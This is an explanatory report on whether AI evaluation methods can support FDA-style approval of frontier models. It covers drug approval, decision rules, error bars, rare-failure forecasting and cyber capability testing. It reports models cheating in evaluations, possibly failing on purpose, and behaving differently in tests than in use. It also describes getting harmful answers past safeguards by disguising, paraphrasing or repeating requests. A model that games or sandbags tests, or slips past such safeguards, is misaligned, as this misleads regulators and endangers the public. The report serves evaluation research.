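# AI evaluation and testing methods as a precondition for approval-based regulation

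## What approval regulation is and what it asks of tests

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a product and may not release it until a regulator has examined the results and given permission. The best-known example is how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls new medicines. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some technology companies have proposed similar regimes for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI at a US congressional hearing in 2023. Drug regulators use testing methods that doctors, chemists and statisticians developed over many decades. Tests of AI models are far newer, and much of the dispute over an "FDA for AI" is about whether a regulator could base a decision on them.

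### Testing joined to a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation by two powers. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product. It then uses the test data to approve or veto all or part of that step.

Each power strengthens the other. A firm will usually settle for less evidence before a launch than the regulator wants, so the veto makes it test more. The veto also gives the regulator a say in how the firm tests, since a badly run trial will not get a product approved. A drug company with other molecules in development also has good reason to behave well towards the agency that will rule on those too. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who studied the FDA as a model for AI, stressed in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *An FDA for AI?*, that approval regulation requires the developer to show that its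 product is safe, whereas a government institute with early access to a model has to find the dangers itself.

Many regimes include testing but give regulators no power to veto a product. The FDA inspects food, but new foods do not generally need its approval as new drugs do, as Carpenter (2024) pointed out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government but did not let it refuse a release. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large AI developers to hire independent auditors, with the first annual audits due from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor and developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the report, as Crowell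 & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains, but no official has to approve a model based on the audit. At the federal level, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order on voluntary reviews before release, states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Checking conformity with standards comes closer to approval regulation. The EU's AI Act provides for an assessment before a high-risk AI system goes into use, in which the assessor compares the system with requirements written in advance for a whole class of products. By contrast, a drug regulator weighs the evidence on one product and can refuse approval or ask for another trial if the evidence is unconvincing.

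The quality of a test matters more when a regulator can block a product based on the result. A poor test misinforms its readers under a reporting duty, but under approval regulation it can lead the regulator to approve an unsafe product (a false approval) or refuse a safe one (a false refusal).

### How a new drug reaches the market

A drug developer starts in the laboratory and with animals. Before it gives the drug to people it must send the FDA its animal and toxicity data, details of manufacture and a plan for the first trials. A team of specialists then has 30 days to review the file, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. The team can order a "clinical hold" if, for example, the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, or if the application contains too little information about that risk. These early tests cannot show that a drug is fit for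 sale. They show that it is safe enough to try on people. (A rule that the FDA (2026) issued in September confirms that developers may use other methods where appropriate, such as human cells or computer models, and leaves the standard of evidence unchanged.)

Three phases of human trials follow. In Phase 1, 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug over several months while researchers work out what dose the body tolerates and what the acute side effects are. In Phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug for up to two years. Phase 2 trials are too small to establish that the drug works, but they add safety data and help researchers frame the questions for Phase 3. Phase 3 trials enrol 300 to 3,000 patients and last one to four years. They test whether the drug benefits a particular group of people, and they provide most of the safety data because smaller or shorter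 studies can miss less common side effects.

The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25 to 30% from Phase 3. At those rates, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. The tests therefore screen out most candidates before any official has to refuse them.

A trial also needs an agreed measure of success. According to a study of the FDA by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, agency staff and the manufacturer settle on an "end point", an outcome suited to the disease. Some end points are surrogates, such as tumour shrinkage, which researchers can observe much sooner than they can learn whether patients live longer. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields of medicine, most or all new drugs now win approval on surrogates. The practice is controversial, and it makes sense only where the surrogate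 correlates with the outcome that patients care about.

The developer next assembles an application reporting all its studies, from the animal data to Phase 3. The FDA's *Step 4* describes the review. The review team can refuse an incomplete application. Otherwise, it spends six to ten months on the review, in which a pharmacologist examines the animal data while a medical officer and a statistician examine the clinical data. Inspectors visit the trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld results. A senior official makes the decision, and the agency and the company then work out the label, which tells doctors what the drug is for and how to use it. For decades the FDA expected two large trials, but since February 2026 its default has been one trial with confirmatory evidence. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports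 that former officials criticized the change.

Testing continues after approval because, according to the FDA's *Step 5*, it is impossible to have complete information about a drug's safety at that point. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report problems, and the agency can add warnings or take stronger measures. A company that wants to change a drug's formulation or dose strength must generally get the agency's permission. The regulator has less power over firms at this stage. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

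### The conditions that make it work

All this rests on circumstances that are easy to overlook, and most of Carpenter and Ezell's paper is about whether AI shares them.

A regulator must be able to identify what it is regulating and whom. A drug molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, so evidence from thousands of patients applies to the same product. Its maker is also easy to identify, because drug development is expensive and a company must claim the molecule to patent it. An AI model is less stable, because its developer or users can train it further or build it into software that gives it new tools, and any such change may alter the risk. The leading developers are well known for now, but cheaper training methods could increase their number, and the company that deploys a model is often not the one that trained it.

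The harms have to be known and measurable. With drugs, regulators know where to look for most of what can go wrong. Many medicines strain the liver, for instance, and there are established ways to measure the damage, estimate its probability and predict its effect on the patient. Trials are also large enough for ordinary statistics to apply. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet supply such probabilities for frontier AI. They cite the economist Frank Knight, who described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot say how likely each one is. Some AI harms may not even have been identified. The AI Now Institute sees a related difficulty in the generality of the models. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for a stated use, but nobody knows all the uses people will find for a general-purpose model.

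Testing and development have to be visible to the regulator. Clinical trials involve hospitals, funding agencies and outside statisticians, and the FDA has a record of the drug before the first volunteer takes it. A company would also struggle to sell a secret medicine, because insurers and prescribers would want to know what it was. AI developers share much less. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell found that developers' record-keeping was inconsistent and incomplete, and that some internal testing might not be recorded at all. For comparison, they mention that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Development may be easier to detect than testing, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners could notice it.

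Finally, the rules have to be enforceable. Drug rules are easier to enforce because the number of companies is manageable and each has a business to lose. AI firms could move to a country with laxer rules, or a foreign laboratory could build its own model. A model that fails its tests also poses a danger that a failed drug hardly does, because someone could steal the file and run it. For that reason, Carpenter and Ezell ask whether a regulator would need to approve large training runs as well as releases.

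Better tests would help with only some of this. Measuring harm depends almost entirely on testing methods. Identifying the product depends on them in part, because a regulator needs some test to tell whether an altered model is still in effect the one it approved. Visible testing depends more on records, access and inspectors. No test will stop a firm from training a model in secret.

Carpenter and Ezell single out two impediments as the greatest. The first is the difficulty of enforcing rigorous testing requirements and restrictions on development and deployment. The second, which they call "perhaps most important", is that AI evaluation bears little resemblance to drug regulation, with its large samples and well-defined risks, because there are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. A drug trial counts what happens to its participants, but nobody can run a trial in which a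 model is free to cause a catastrophe. Testers therefore have to measure something else and argue from that to the danger, much as a drug company does with a surrogate end point, but they have no patient outcomes to check the measure against.

Carpenter and Ezell say explicitly that they offer no "impossibility result" for approval regulation of AI. The conditions it requires might be met later, through policy or changes in the industry; drug approval itself took most of a century to evolve. They also don't claim that approval is the right end point for AI regulation, or that other kinds of rule must fall short. *An FDA for AI?* is best read as a list of questions to investigate. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which makes a case for approval regulation of frontier models, includes measures that governments should pursue before applying it.

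### The tests that exist for AI models

A regulator reviewing a frontier model today would find several kinds of assessment, which people often group together as "safety testing".

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not it normally would. The executive order of June 2026 in the Federal Register, for example, calls for a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A regulator uses such a test to learn whether a model could contribute to a particular harm at all. If the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's capabilities, a low score may be enough reassurance about that harm. A high score does not settle whether the model is safe to release, since a capable model may still be safe if it is well behaved and well guarded.

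Behaviour evaluations, also called propensity evaluations, measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers might give a model a job that it can finish sooner by breaking a rule, and count how often it breaks the rule. From these tests, the regulator wants to learn whether the model would do harm that nobody asked it to do. Carpenter and Ezell mention the concern that training may lead advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in actual use.

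Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from misusing a capable model. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for suspicious activity. To test them, someone might take a request the model should refuse, disguise it as fiction or spread it over several conversations, and record how many versions get through. From the results, the regulator learns whether people who would abuse a dangerous ability can gain access to it.

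Red-teaming is an organised search for failures by people or programs acting as adversaries. It is commonly used to test safeguards, but red teams also look for other faults, such as ways to make a model reveal private data. The results show a regulator which failures a determined opponent can find. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial supervisors run, and see the same weakness in both, which is that testers try only the scenarios they have already imagined. None of the stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis included a large enough fall in house prices. The AI Now Institute is more critical and holds that red-teaming does not substantiate any claim of safety, partly because companies choose their own measures and procedures. A regulator could fix that problem by setting the measures and procedures itself, but it would find it harder to make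 testers think of scenarios they had missed.

In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the developer nor the regulator assesses a model or the company behind it. The regulator needs to know whether it can believe the developer's submission, so an auditor might rerun a sample of the developer's evaluations and compare the results with those submitted, much as FDA inspectors visit trial sites. How much an audit reveals depends on the standard the auditor applies. In Illinois, auditors will assess companies against the companies' own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a developer with a weak safety plan could pass by following it.

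## How much evidence an approval decision needs

How much evidence a regulator should demand depends on how harmful a false approval and a false refusal would each be. The basic rule is to approve a product if its expected benefit, given the test results, exceeds its expected harm.

Suppose that releasing a safe model brings a net benefit B, releasing an unsafe one does a net harm H, and refusing approval changes nothing. Let p be the probability that the model is unsafe, given the evaluation results. Approval makes sense when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × H, which rearranges to p < B/(B + H). If an unsafe model would do 99 times as much harm as a safe one would do good, the regulator has to be more than 99% sure that the model is safe before approving it.

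For some drugs, the same rule sets a low bar for approval. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) uses estimates in which an effective drug for a severe disease does ten times as much good as an ineffective one does harm. At that ratio, approval is worthwhile even if the drug is 90% likely to be ineffective. For a milder disease, the estimated good is only four-sevenths of the harm, so the drug must have at least a 64% chance of working. Isakov and colleagues (2019), whose analysis supplied these estimates, recommended significance thresholds from 1% to 30%, depending on the class of drug. Regulators customarily use 5%.

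To turn the rule into a requirement for a test, the regulator also needs the share of unsafe products that pass (the false-pass rate, a) and the share of safe products that pass (s). Passing the test multiplies the odds that a product is unsafe by a/s, and approval is right only if the resulting odds are below B/H. For the model whose possible harm is 99 times its benefit, if half of all applicants are unsafe and 80% of safe ones pass, the false-pass rate has to be below about 0.8%. If only one applicant in ten is unsafe, the rate has to be below about 7%.

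A stricter pass mark reduces false approvals but also leads regulators to reject more safe models, so only more or better evidence can reduce both errors at once. Applying the rule also requires quantifying the benefits and harms, which nobody can yet do for some AI risks.

### Applicants who know more than the regulator

The decision rule takes the test results as given, but a firm chooses which products to submit and how long to test them. Economists and political scientists have therefore modelled approval as a game. In a model that Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting published in 2007, as Carpenter and Ezell describe it, the firm initially knows its product's quality more precisely than the regulator does, but everyone can see every experiment, so the firm cannot hide a bad result. Carpenter and Ezell concede that this assumption is a simplification even for drugs, since a company may see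 parts of the Phase 3 records that the regulator does not. The assumption is much less accurate for AI developers, who can run most tests in private.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) focuses on the cost of evidence. In its model, an "informer", such as a drug company, pays for research step by step in the hope of persuading an "evaluator" to grant approval. The paper compares the outcome with a benchmark from the statistician Abraham Wald, in which a single decision-maker bears all the costs and receives all the benefits. That decision-maker keeps testing until the evidence points clearly enough either way that another test would not be worth its cost. The paper also finds that when information is costly enough, society does best to leave the decision to the informer rather than give the evaluator a veto.

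Bates and colleagues consider a firm that knows whether its product is good and a regulator that doesn't. Their example is about ineffective drugs, but the arithmetic is the same for an unsafe AI model. Testing costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion in profit, and 5% of bad products pass. A firm with a bad product can expect 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million, from applying. After paying for the test, it gains $40 million on average, so it has a reason to apply. If approval were worth only $100 million, the firm would lose $5 million on average and would have no reason to apply.

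In general, a firm that knows its product is bad gains a × R − C on average from taking the test, where a is the false-pass rate, R is the profit from approval and C is the cost of the test. To make that a loss, the regulator has to keep a below C/R. In the example, this limit is 1%, so a test that passed only 0.5% of bad products would turn the firm's average gain of $40 million into an average loss of $5 million.

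Deterring applicants who know their products are bad matters because they can greatly outnumber honest applicants. Suppose there are 20 bad products for every good one, and all of them are submitted for approval. If the test passes 5% of bad products and 80% of good ones, about 56% of approved products will be bad. If the regulator deters everyone with a bad product from applying, all approved products will be good.

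Bates and colleagues applied this calculation to three simplified versions of drug approval, assuming that the final trials cost $50 million. The table gives the average gain or loss to a company that knowingly submits a placebo.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both successful | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
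| One trial, stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | about 0 | +$450 million |
| Two trials, either successful | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The bottom row is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but Bates and colleagues point out that the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. The middle row resembles the FDA's new one-trial default. On these figures, a fixed standard of evidence that deters bluffing for an ordinary drug does not deter it for a blockbuster.

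Frontier models look more like the blockbusters. The C in the formula covers only what the firm must still spend to apply, so it excludes training, which a developer has already paid for by the time it submits a finished model. If the remaining tests cost $1 million and approval is worth $10 billion, the false-pass rate has to be below 1 in 10,000. A regulator could relax that requirement by charging a large application fee, or by imposing penalties that make a false approval less profitable. A developer's reputation and its exposure to lawsuits also relax it, though the basic formula leaves them out.

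Deterrence works only on firms that are nearly certain their product is unsafe. In the earlier example of the $10 million test with the stricter 0.5% false-pass rate, if 80% of safe products pass, a firm that is 99% sure its product is unsafe has about a 1.3% chance of approval. That chance is worth $13 million on average, so the firm still applies. Most AI developers will be unsure about their own models, so a regulator that deters firms that know their products are unsafe must still apply the decision rule to everyone else.

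Later work deals with this uncertainty more directly. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) models a firm that does not know the truth but has private beliefs about it. The regulator offers a menu of tests at different costs so that the firm's choice reveals something about those beliefs. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), Hossain, Chen and Chen work out which threshold best balances false approvals against false refusals when the threshold affects who applies. They check their model against public data on drug approvals.

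### Repeated attempts

An AI developer can rerun an evaluation for the price of the computing time, perhaps with a slightly altered model or a new sample of questions, whereas a drug company can rarely afford to repeat a large trial until the drug passes by chance. If each attempt independently has probability *a* of passing an unsafe model, the probability of at least one pass in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*. With a false-pass rate of 5%, that probability is 40% for ten attempts and 64% for twenty. Even at 0.5%, it is 39% for a hundred attempts.

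Cheaper attempts also require a lower false-pass rate to deter firms from retrying. A firm that has just failed will try again if the false-pass rate times the value of approval (a × R) exceeds the cost of one more attempt. If an attempt costs $10,000 and approval is worth $1 billion, the false-pass rate has to be below 1 in 100,000 to deter it. These figures assume that each attempt is independent. A model that fails a test by a wide margin will probably fail the same test again, so the danger is greatest with models near the pass mark and with tests that the developer can vary.

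The regulator can require developers to register every attempt, and can set a stricter threshold the more attempts it allows. If it allows 20 attempts and wants an overall false-pass rate of 1%, the rate for each attempt must be about 0.05%. This method is crude because it fixes the number of attempts in advance and penalises a developer who only wants to collect more data.

A more flexible method uses an e-value, a score for the evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is bad. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives as the reason to use one that an ordinary significance test does nothing to discourage applicants who know their product is a placebo. Bates and colleagues proved that a scheme deters such applicants exactly when the profit it allows is the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value. A firm with a bad product then gets back, on average, no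 more than it spent on the trial. They also proved that schemes of this kind give the best worst-case result for a regulator with no idea how many applicants have bad products.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the idea to a firm that can keep testing and stop whenever it likes. They use a running score that averages at most 1 for a bad product, no matter when the firm stops. A bad product's score therefore has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100.

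The regulator can grant partial approvals at set levels of such a score. Suppose the entry cost is $10 million. A limited licence worth $100 million, granted at a score of 20, has an expected value of at most $5 million to an applicant with a bad product, since at most one bad product in 20 reaches that score. A wider licence worth a further $2.5 billion, granted at a score of 500, also adds at most $5 million. Together these equal the entry cost, so an applicant with a bad product cannot expect to profit by applying. The guarantee holds only if every trial counts towards the score. A developer who tests in secret and submits only the luckiest run can defeat it, and could defeat a simple limit on attempts in the same way.

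### Error bars

An AI model's test score depends partly on chance, because the test contains only some of the questions it might have contained and the model may answer the same question differently each time. In the guide *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. If a model gets a proportion x of n independent questions right, the standard error is the square root of x(1 − x)/n, and the true score lies within about two standard errors of the measured score with 95% confidence.

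Suppose that a regulator will not approve models that can complete more than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and that a new model completes 17 out of 100. The standard error is 3.8 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 24%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, and a result of 170 out of 1,000 would narrow the range to between 15% and 19%. Because approval regulation puts the burden of proof on the developer, the top of the range should have to fall below the limit, not just the measured score.

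The formula overstates the precision of a test whose questions come in groups. Several questions may concern the same passage of text, or a test may contain one question in ten languages, and a model that gets one right will probably get the others right too. Miller adjusted the standard errors of three well-known tests for this grouping. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, the adjusted error was three times as large, about what 1,000 independent questions would give. A regulator could overestimate precision in the same way by treating a thousand variations on a few dozen dangerous requests as independent questions.

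Running each question several times averages out the model's inconsistency but does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's worked example, two answers per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question on the same test, since the same questions tend to be hard for both and much of the noise cancels out. A regulator could use this comparison to check whether a new model is more dangerous than one it has already approved. It would first need to confirm that the test was large enough to detect a difference that mattered. Otherwise, a finding of "no significant difference" might only mean that the test was too small.

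Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Many of the tests that matter most for frontier models are small, because experts have to write and check them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. To check the standard method on small tests, they simulated 80,000 sets of results, with 3 to 100 questions each, from models whose true scores they knew. Even with 100 questions, ranges that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger for smaller tests. The adjustment for clusters was also unreliable in small samples.

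The standard formula for error works worst for a safety regulator when a test finds no failures, because it then gives an error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian calculation. For a model with no failures in 20 trials, both give a range for the true failure rate that extends to 16%.

Newer methods try to get more information from small tests. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a statistical model to the results of five attempts at each task and obtains estimates that closely follow those from 80 attempts. This reduces the number of attempts needed per task, but not the number of tasks. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package for small samples, with default methods that its developers chose by simulation.

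*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in accuracy on the wider set. A regulator will nearly always want the wider measure, because users will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark. NIST also tested a method that estimates how hard each question is, using results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. In many cases the method gave narrower error ranges than the usual ones, but it requires more assumptions.

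A separate NIST draft from January 2026, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to choose, run and report benchmarks. It is voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. A regulator cannot use any of these calculations to determine whether a benchmark measures the right thing.

### Failures too rare for a test to catch

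If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, and n is large, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A model that fails with probability p on each trial has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing all n without a failure, and setting that chance equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n.

Ten thousand trials with no observed failures are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot establish that. A tester would need about three billion such trials to show that a billion uses would produce no more than one failure on average. The upper limit of 3 in 10,000 assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles.

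The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. If none of the 3,000 patients in a Phase 3 trial has a particular side effect, the result is still consistent with a true rate of 1 in 1,000. Regulators can accept that because a side effect harms patients one at a time and doctors report cases after approval. Language models answer billions of queries a day, so a rate that would be tolerable for a drug can produce a great many failures before anyone reacts.

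The false-pass rates that deterrence requires would also be hard to verify. Under the 3/n bound, showing that fewer than 1% of unsafe models pass would require testing about 300 independent models known to be unsafe and catching every one. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 such models. Nobody has such a collection of frontier models, although researchers can make some unsafe models on purpose.

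A more basic problem is that the bound holds only if the trials resemble a random sample of later use. People who want a model to misbehave choose their requests, reword them, retry after a refusal and share what works. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer each time, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeating a request raises the chance of getting a harmful answer. The study put 313 harmful requests, without any special tricks, to five openly available, safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each, it produced at least one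 harmful answer for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of the models also changed with the number of attempts, so a regulator comparing them on single answers could have judged the wrong one safer.

Rewording requests also made a large difference, even without any attempt to break the safeguards. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times. Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when given the most effective paraphrase. The average failure rate over a fixed list of prompts can therefore be tiny even when a user could quickly get a harmful answer by trying a few different wordings.

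### Forecasting from smaller samples

Since nobody can run three billion trials before a release, researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from fewer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, rather than recording whether a single answer was harmful, because a prompt can be close to causing a failure without causing one. It then examines how the highest probabilities in the sample rise as the sample gets larger. The worst of 1,000 prompts will usually be worse than the worst of 100, and the worst of 100,000 worse still.

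Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Based on extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, they expect the score of the worst prompt among n to rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small evaluation and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They sampled 100 to 1,000 of these as an evaluation and predicted how likely the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others was to elicit the instructions. They did this for two Claude models and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the predictions fell within a factor of ten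 of the true probability. Across all the combinations, 72% did, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a very wide margin. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

Most of these forecasts were for the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, which a computer can calculate without generating thousands of answers. A smaller experiment sampled answers and counted any that contained a key term, which is closer to real misuse. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice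 questions. The errors were small, but a model's choices in a quiz may not match what it does when it can act freely.

The forecasts depend on good estimates of very small probabilities, which take many answers to get by ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by how likely it was to come from the original model relative to the altered one. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts for one thousandth. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Angell and colleagues could also use these estimates for 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst risks among the remaining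 70%.

This method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so an outside tester could not use it through an ordinary public interface. Angell and colleagues tried it only on small models answering single questions without extended reasoning, and they used another AI model to judge which answers were harmful.

In both sets of experiments, the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues say they did not study adversaries who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it. Their longest forecasts extrapolated to only about a thousand times the sample size, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a million. A regulator could use such a forecast to justify refusing a model or asking for more tests, since a high predicted risk is informative even if it is off by a factor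 of ten. The forecast is weaker grounds for approval, because it may be too low and determined users will try kinds of prompts that the evaluation did not.

A regulator can shorten the extrapolation by letting use grow in stages. After 10,000 clean trials, it might permit a million monitored uses, accepting that up to 300 could go wrong. If monitoring found no failures in that million, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to about 3 in a million for similar use, and the regulator could allow more. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts in the same way during deployment, to estimate how much longer deployment can continue at low risk. Staged approval depends on monitoring that catches the failures, and it suits harms such as fraud or bad medical advice, where society can absorb a few hundred cases while it learns. It would not suit a model that might help someone carry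 out a mass-casualty attack, because a single failure in the first stage could be the catastrophe the regulator was trying to prevent.

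## Measuring dangerous capabilities

When a single instance of a harm would be catastrophic, a regulator has to rely on capability evaluations before release. These evaluations can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but approval usually depends on showing that it lacks one, which is much harder.

### From a threat to a score

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes how a model's release could lead to a particular harm, including the people and steps involved. For example, a criminal with ordinary skills might rent a model and have it take control of the computers on a company's network. Testers use the threat model to identify which abilities matter and what resources the attacker would have.

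Testers then choose tasks to stand in for the steps on that path. For cyberattacks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses short "capture-the-flag" tasks, where the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of data. It also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses results from 71 capture-the-flag tasks and from a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 milestones and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

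A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. They also limit how much work the model can do, usually by capping the number of tokens (word fragments) it reads and writes. The cap should reflect what the attacker in the threat model could afford.

The next step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's full ability with prompts, tools, computing time or further training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. Keeping the two sets separate prevents them from tuning the scaffold to the tasks used to measure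 the model.

Scoring is often automatic, but testers still have to decide what to count. AISI mainly reports the proportion of tasks that a model solved at least once in several attempts. A model that solves a task in 10% of runs has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five. The 41% figure is more relevant if an attacker can retry unnoticed, whereas the 10% figure matters more if the first failure would raise the alarm. Neither figure shows how the model solved the task, so testers also read the transcripts. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

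Finally, testers compare the results with a threshold. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, without human help, the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. No test score translates directly into "many" or "hardened", so the comparison also involves judgement.

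### Why inability is harder to show

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it ran out of tokens, had a poor scaffold, hit a bug, refused the request or failed on purpose. To show that a model can't do the task, testers have to rule out every other explanation for each method an attacker might try.

A developer's simplest argument for release is often that the model lacks the dangerous capability, because the regulator then does not need to assess how well the model's safeguards work. In 2024, AISI published a template for such arguments about cyberattacks. They require evidence that the test tasks represent the threat and that the testers tried at least as hard as an attacker would.

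How hard a test should be depends on the claim it has to support. Tasks meant to show that a model is dangerous should be as hard as the real crime, while tasks meant to show that it is harmless should be easier, because a model that fails the easier version will probably fail the real one too. AISI's earlier cyber ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did well on them, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. If the model had failed despite thorough elicitation, the result would have been more reassuring because the ranges were easier than a well-defended network.

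Developers sometimes have to decide how to treat a model without knowing whether it has a dangerous capability. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. A regulator could adopt the same rule and treat a model as dangerous until the evidence shows that it isn't. It would then approve fewer dangerous models but refuse more safe ones.

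### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability that testers bring out in a model and what a more determined or better-funded user could bring out. The best recent measurements concern computing budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest cyber tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, its estimate for the most capable models rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Its estimate for one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

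AISI says that until recently, extra budget rarely changed the results, because models lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from mistakes. Newer models make better use of long runs. Over the past year of releases, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a regulator relying on low-budget tests would have underestimated both how capable models were and how fast they were improving.

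Low token caps affect the longest tasks most. AISI estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. About 8% of AISI's short cyber tasks could be solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

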